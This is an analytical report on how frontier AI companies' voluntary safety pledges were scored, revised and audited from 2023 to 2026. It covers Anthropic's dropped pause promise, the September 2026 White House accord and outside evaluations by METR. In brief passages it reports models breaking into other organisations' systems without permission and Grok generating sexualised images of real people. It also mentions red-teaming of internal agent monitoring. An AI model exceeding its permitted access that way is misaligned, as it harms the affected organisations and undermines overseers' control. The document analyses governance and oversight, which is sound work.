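The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are narrower and easier to check. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, signatories said they would not develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would decide whether a risk was too high.

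Four more companies later joined the original 16. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve of the 20 signatories, or 60 percent, as having published frameworks. The other eight had not, though publishing a document is about the least a company could do to keep this promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores on each criterion range from 0 to 100 percent, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

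Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and the Emirati company G42 24, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. Most frameworks used wording such as "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and in several, companies measured their risks relative to their competitors'. If every company does that, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their promises.

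Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. They estimate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is a better guide to what is feasible. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and that may have helped G42 come third.

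### Transparency and overall safety practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to their products' economic effects. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

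The three companies that scored highest for transparency, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This is some evidence that buyers push companies to disclose more, because a bank or hospital may ask about training data before it signs a contract. But these companies also prepared their own reports for the index, while the researchers had to search for information on the three lowest scorers. The scores therefore partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting.

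The five Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. So Forum members are not more open than other companies about everything, and their advantage on the White House commitments may be specific to frontier safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than what companies disclose. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included safety tests as well as company documents and survey answers. Experts can easily disagree about such grades, but the institute averaged them and kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the seven disagreed. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI.

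In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. According to the Future of Life Institute, the highest grade was a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. The reviewers criticised four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

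### Where the scores disagree

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | Transparency, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Middle group | Fourth of nine |
| IBM | 53% | Not scored | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |
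| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 14 out of 100 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | Bottom group | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead three of the four columns, so their lead probably doesn't depend on one team's choice of questions. It could still partly reflect overlap between the scorers, since Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the transparency index and the two teams share members.

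The ranking of the lower-scoring companies depends on what the researchers measure. Meta's framework scored one point more than Google DeepMind's, too small a difference to mean much when scoring involves so much judgement. But another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, whereas broader scorecards also count safety research and published test results.

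IBM is an even clearer example. It scored highest on transparency, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not list it among the companies with published frameworks, even though it signed the Seoul commitments. A customer who wants to know where training data came from and a regulator worried about a catastrophe could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the company.

### Secret compliance and empty disclosure

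Only the sixth of the eight White House promises committed companies to publish what they did. The other seven account for 23 of the 30 indicators, so a company could keep all seven and still fail all 23. A company may have good reason to say little about how it protects model weights, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company passed each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

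A company can also pass without doing much good. Meta received a passing score for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. A safety framework can score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scores may encourage companies to make impressive commitments mainly to improve their reputations.

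Scoring a document also doesn't measure whether the company follows it. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The framework still scored 16 percent, the same as Nvidia's. The Future of Life Institute can take such conduct into account, but its reviewers rely heavily on published evidence and on companies' answers to its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in that survey for the first time in late 2025.

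The scores also do not establish what companies would have done without a pledge. For example, Salesforce received a passing score for protecting children because of its role in a task force, but the evidence for that role dates from 2019, four years before the company signed the White House commitments. The score describes the company fairly, but the commitments cannot have led it to take on that role.

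### Making promises easier to check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification.

A precise commitment states a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protecting children" could become a promise to test every new model for its ability to produce abuse images and publish the results. Breaking this promise would do more harm to a company's reputation, because the company could no longer meet it with a loosely related partnership. Legislators would also have something definite to enforce if they later turned the promise into law. However, companies might promise less, as several platforms did when audits of the European disinformation code approached.

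Targeted commitments give different duties to companies that do different work. A model developer might promise to protect its weights, while a company that builds products on other firms' models might promise to test them. This would mainly help peer monitoring, since companies with the same duty can compare their methods and recognise a rival's excuses. The 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent already took this approach, with separate duties for Meta and Microsoft.

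So that the public can verify compliance, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months on what it did to keep each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. Such reports would increase buyer pressure and the damage to a company's reputation when it falls short, because journalists and customers could find the gap without reading hundreds of documents. The researchers also want companies to explain what they changed because of the pledge. A company's own answer would be weak evidence, but outsiders could check it if the company had published a description of its practices before signing.

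Outside auditors could check these reports and examine security measures that a company shouldn't publish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, under the voluntary accord of September 2026, frontier developers have until 31 December to hire such auditors.

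## How AI companies' pledges changed between 2023 and 2026

A score describes a company's promises on one date, often before the company has had to give up much to keep them. Revisions and missed deadlines can reveal more about why companies keep promises, because by then the company has had to choose between the promise and something else it wanted.

### The deadline set at Seoul

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had about nine months to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the summit, but the commitments probably prompted some of the others. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached, which would be unlikely if each had been working to its own timetable. Missing the deadline would have been embarrassing because anyone could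 see whether a company had published.

Some companies missed the Paris summit deadline anyway. xAI had only a draft framework ready, promised a final version within three months and took six. IBM and Mistral were among the eight signatories that still had no framework when METR counted.

Companies also published reports on individual models late or not at all. In 2023 Google and OpenAI had promised the White House a public report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, explaining to TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". xAI, which hadn't signed the White House commitments, published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model.

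Google and OpenAI could argue that they had kept their promise, since it covered only "significant" releases. The vague wording made the delays possible, but it doesn't explain why companies took advantage of it. OpenAI had published a report on the day it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made any promise to the White House. By 2025 companies were releasing models much more often, and delaying a launch to finish a report is a bigger disadvantage when a rival may launch first.

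### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if it rated the model's risk medium or lower after safeguards. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

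The reasoning is that once people can get dangerous help from one company's model, another company's safeguards protect the public less. But the clause makes OpenAI's promise depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor, much as TikTok made its fact-checking in Europe depend on Meta's. Competition was intense when OpenAI added the clause. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap rival model in January, and the Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving safety testers days instead of the months they once had.

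### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) called the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment that would "evolve over time". Under the policy, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written to support a British government initiative, Anthropic described a "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures.

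Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper for the research institute GovAI. They found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its clause, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed this.

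The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes several smaller retreats before the large one:

| Date | Earlier promise | Revised promise | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adopt stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and adapt without human help | Test the model further and prepare the safeguards faster | Those abilities, at the level first chosen, don't require the safeguards |
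| October 2024 | Reassess a model after three months of improvements | Reassess it after six months | Frequent tests left too little time to develop better ones |
| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests by the time a model reaches the current level | Review every threshold whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Secure models against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and any working for a state | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
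| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Pause only in certain situations, which depend on competitors | A company that pauses alone may leave careless developers in the lead |

Anthropic seems to have made the first change because of what it had learned. Originally, a model crossed the company's threshold if it succeeded at least 10% of the time on each of at least half of a set of tasks. This was precise, but *Responsible Scaling*, an early critique from the think tank IAPS, objected that it was hard to relate to the risk to society. Anthropic later decided that it had set the threshold too low, and explained why.

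Learning is a less convincing explanation for the change in May 2025. Eight days before launching the first model that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic narrowed the threats that security had to withstand. Its explanation may be correct, but a company has an obvious motive to find a requirement excessive just before it applies.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, but security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry.

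Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither delay would give a careless rival an advantage.

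Anthropic replaced the broader promise with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It also began publishing a "roadmap" of safety goals and grading its own progress. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite by listing what had gone wrong with the old policy. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove them dangerous either. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. American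 politics had also turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

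### Competition, vague thresholds or new evidence

Vague thresholds explain why the policy failed to persuade outsiders, but not why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the biological threshold, it adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The policy therefore worked despite the uncertainty, and Anthropic called the burden reasonable. If vague thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic could also have rewritten them and kept the promise.

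New evidence is also a weak explanation, at least for the pause. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models from the most capable hackers was "currently not possible", but RAND published that report in 2024. Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those requirements applied. By 2026, it had learned that this help was not coming soon.

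Competition is the best explanation because it accounts for which promises survived. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and gave up those that might force it to stop. Competition predated 2026, however, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The main change was that its models were getting closer to the thresholds that would trigger burdensome requirements, while no law held its rivals to the same requirements. In the illustrative inequality, this is a rise in c, the cost of keeping a promise, when a rival refuses to join.

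Pressure from the US Defense Department is a possible alternative explanation for Anthropic's change to its safety pledge. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* points out that the department was threatening the company at the time. But that dispute was about military uses of Anthropic's models, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had pushed for the change for about a year.

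Commercial motives are harder to rule out. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in its AI Safety Newsletter that frontier companies were weakening their promises as the profits at stake grew, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing highly dangerous AI. Anthropic says that falling behind rivals is bad for safety as well as for business. On that view, either motive would lead to the same decision. The two would lead to different decisions if Anthropic's competitors were all taking strong precautions and it could gain commercially by doing less. Keeping its remaining promise to match them would then cost it money without protecting it from any careless rival.

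### November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing before its stock-market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its February policy defined the threshold as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 average pace, into one. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such acceleration. The company said it was relying on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", although METR had estimated days earlier that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on some tasks.

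Under the February policy, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to work on security, keep central records of its AI development and look for dangerous behaviour in its models, but not to stop. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy used the same measure for its most advanced research threshold and implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Less than nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic was therefore close to the point where it might have had to pause. The old policy might not have required a pause yet, because the announcement concerned future models and the old threshold depended on what a model could do.

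On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings even if they disagreed about whether it should have kept the pause.

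Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a delay that no policy had required. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general releases. The difference matters because a company that postpones only a release can continue its research.

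Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The critics' statement may have contributed, but he had called for slower development earlier in the autumn. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about safety, because rumours had also spread that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If investors did welcome the delay, a short delay may do a company less commercial harm than the February argument about competition implies.

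The new promise is also hard to check. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders cannot tell what would satisfy Anthropic. Similarly, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The 2023 policy at least named the capabilities that would require the company to act.

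### Honest learning or a promise that became expensive

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the February rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic probably would not have paused under the old policy. It could have used the exception for competitors instead, which would have given it a motive to understate the danger its own models added. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop. Anthropic's announcement on 10 November fits this argument, because admitting it had reached the threshold no longer required a pause.

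Anthropic says it also built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet the old policy's ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some governments later made such frameworks compulsory. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a promise can have substantial effects before a company abandons part of it.

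Anthropic has kept some of its softer promises as well. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. This is evidence that achievable goals can motivate a company's staff, though Anthropic judged the result itself and, because it chose the goal, could have picked one it expected to meet.

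The case against Anthropic is based on the direction and timing of its changes. If it were only correcting mistakes, we would expect some revisions to make its promises more demanding. It did add duties to publish reports and seek outside reviews, but these are far less demanding than a pause. It weakened the promises that could have stopped its work, and removed the main one before the stricter thresholds applied. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, whereas a report in which it admitted high risk would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports.

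Both accounts are partly right, but about different promises. Learning explains many of the changes to tests and thresholds, where Anthropic could say what it had got wrong. Competitive pressure better explains why it dropped its promise to pause, because its own stated reason was that competitors might not stop. Admitting this was more honest than keeping a promise it didn't expect to honour, but it meant the promise could not restrain the company when people had most wanted it to.

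### The White House accord

Anthropic also joined a collective pledge that autumn. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
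2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories were under pressure to act, with congressional elections five weeks away. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

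The accord followed another voluntary arrangement. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Trump signed an order in June asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

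The September accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

The accord initially had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed deadlines with the White House task force, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now taking xAI's place on the list. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates, which suggest some tests of each commitment:

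| Commitment | Deadline | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | A company has no standards, writes ones that no model could fail, or releases a model that fails them |
| Internal safety team | Form it by 31 December | The team doesn't exist, or managers can ignore its findings |
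| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December | A company hires nobody, denies the auditor access, or never lets the audit finish |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January | The committee doesn't meet, or leaves serious problems unfixed |

Only some of these failures would mean missing a deadline. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have met that day's deadline even if the auditor never completes an assessment, because the assessment has no deadline. The promise about the board meeting is weaker still because it uses the word "aim".

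### What the accord relies on

The accord relies mainly on the threat of reputational damage. Like the Seoul signatories, each company has made a public promise with a deadline, so journalists can ask on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to learn what the auditor discovers, because the companies have committed to sending the findings to a board committee but not to publishing them. A company could therefore fail an audit without losing any customers or goodwill.

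An independent committee could still act on a bad report, but only if directors were willing and able to overrule the company's executives. That may be difficult at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls the company.

Another problem is that companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards they write for themselves have to be in place. Like Responsible Care's outside certification, the audits may achieve little unless the standards cover results as well as procedures, for example by specifying what a safe model must not do.

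The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. This may help them learn from one another, but it is weaker than peer monitoring because they did not agree to inspect or punish each other. Microsoft and Amazon, two large AI developers, did not sign the accord.

The threat of government action behind the accord is weak. The signatories accept that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, which would make the accord a trial run for regulation, but it could also forestall regulation. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.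 If officials cite the accord as a reason to reject a law and the audits then reveal little, the result will resemble what health researchers found with many food industry pledges.

Even if all six companies meet the deadlines, the accord may not be the reason. Anthropic had already committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and its February policy provided for a yearly outside review of its procedures. If Anthropic hires an auditor, that would therefore be weak evidence that the accord changed anything. xAI is a better test because it was late with both its framework and Grok 4's model card. If it hires a credible auditor, gives that auditor real access and delays a model because of what the auditor finds, that would be stronger evidence that the accord caused the change.

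## Whether the mechanisms' conditions hold for frontier AI companies

Nobody will know for some months whether the September 2026 accord has changed what AI companies do. In the meantime, a few other industries that have run voluntary safety programmes for decades can offer some guidance. Their experience can show that a mechanism has worked and under what circumstances, but not which of those circumstances mattered, and AI may lack the important ones.

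Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories, regulators' documents and experts' assessments. They argue that voluntary initiatives can help govern AI by drawing on companies' own expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. But they describe such groups as key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, so we cannot learn from their comparison how often similar groups fail.

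In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill looked for programmes that oil companies could copy and found two failures. In 2004, the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks had badly misjudged their mortgage investments. Electric utilities promised to manage toxic coal ash themselves, and the government held off regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement but not replace a regulator. Its comparisons need some care, because it also attributed Responsible Care's success to peer pressure, although that programme's members did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

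In aviation, the regulator takes part in the voluntary programmes. American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a joint safety team in the late 1990s to look for common causes of accidents. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to committees that include the FAA, usually without punishment. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, though new aircraft and regulations also contributed. Airlines can learn from pilots' reports because pilots make many small mistakes for every crash. AI companies also have near misses, such as the break-ins by their models that several disclosed in 2026. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but only with each other.

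### How nuclear companies inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission on the oil spill described how it worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

1. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff of other utilities who join for that inspection.
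2. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 means problems serious enough to shut the plant.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot.
4. The industry's mutual insurer can look at the grades, and it charges poorly rated sites more.
5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. The NRC can close a plant.

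The nuclear executives cared about one another's grades partly because an accident anywhere could ruin them all. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one told Claims Journal (2010). Devanney, a blogger and critic of nuclear regulation, points out that American law also in effect made the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

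INPO needed help from the regulator, the NRC, to establish its authority. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan to reopen, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Without the shutdown, the owner might have kept ignoring INPO.

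The average American reactor ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell sharply. Stricter regulation could explain some of this. Utilities also had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice, because they earn more from reactors that run reliably. The system also missed problems. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that NRC officials delayed an inspection of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2001, partly to protect its owner's finances. Workers later found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

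| Nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rivals' staff help to inspect every site | No company inspects another |
| Chief executives learn one another's grades | Companies have no common grades |
| An insurer charges more for a bad grade | No insurer has similar information or influence |
| A federal regulator can close a plant | No American agency licenses frontier models |
| Most utilities had their own regional customers | Companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors |
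| Plants use a few well-known designs | Methods change quickly, and companies keep them secret |

Some of these differences could change after an accident. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed study of INPO, Rees found that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. The utilities became a close group afterwards, so AI companies' present rivalry does not rule out the same change. But a disaster isn't always enough. Oil companies created a safety centre in 2011, after Deepwater Horizon, but put it inside their lobbying association, against the commission's advice.

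### Whether rivals can see a breach

Peer monitoring works only if companies can tell when a competitor has broken a promise. An AI company's rivals cannot see whether it secured a model properly, ignored a worrying test or used a dangerous model internally for months before release.

Outside evaluators can see some of this. The most detailed example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because the company's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined training data, staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

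Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up.

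Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it shows why peer monitoring is harder in AI than in nuclear power. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when an inspector from Georgia learned how it trained its operators, but an AI company could lose its lead if it let a competitor inspect its research. AI companies therefore most want to keep out the people best able to recognise a breach.

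METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

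Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The criticism may have prompted this, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is a clearer case of outside inspection changing a company's conduct. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

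These evaluations depend on the company's permission, and the terms have varied considerably. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers where redactions mattered. METR appears to be independent, since in May METR (2026) had published its view that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

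An evaluator without legal powers still cannot require companies to give it access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as participants in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Legislators could then check METR's judgement, and if they kept the details secret, rivals would not see them.

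### Customers, staff and insurers

A breach hurts a company through its reputation only if people notice it, care about it and can take their money or labour elsewhere. Customers of AI companies can change supplier fairly easily, but they seem to care mostly about other things. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Some customers may have objected but stayed because they needed the product, while others may not have regarded the change as a breach.

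xAI had a more obvious safety failure in January 2026, when its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. Yet xAI completed a $20 billion funding round that same month, and the US Defense Department said it would put Grok on its networks.

The next month, the department used its buying power in the other direction. It demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to exclude it from military work as a "supply-chain risk". Many consumers approved of the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. So consumers sometimes reward a company for keeping to its principles, even when a powerful buyer punishes it, but surveillance is easier for them to understand than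 the security of model weights.

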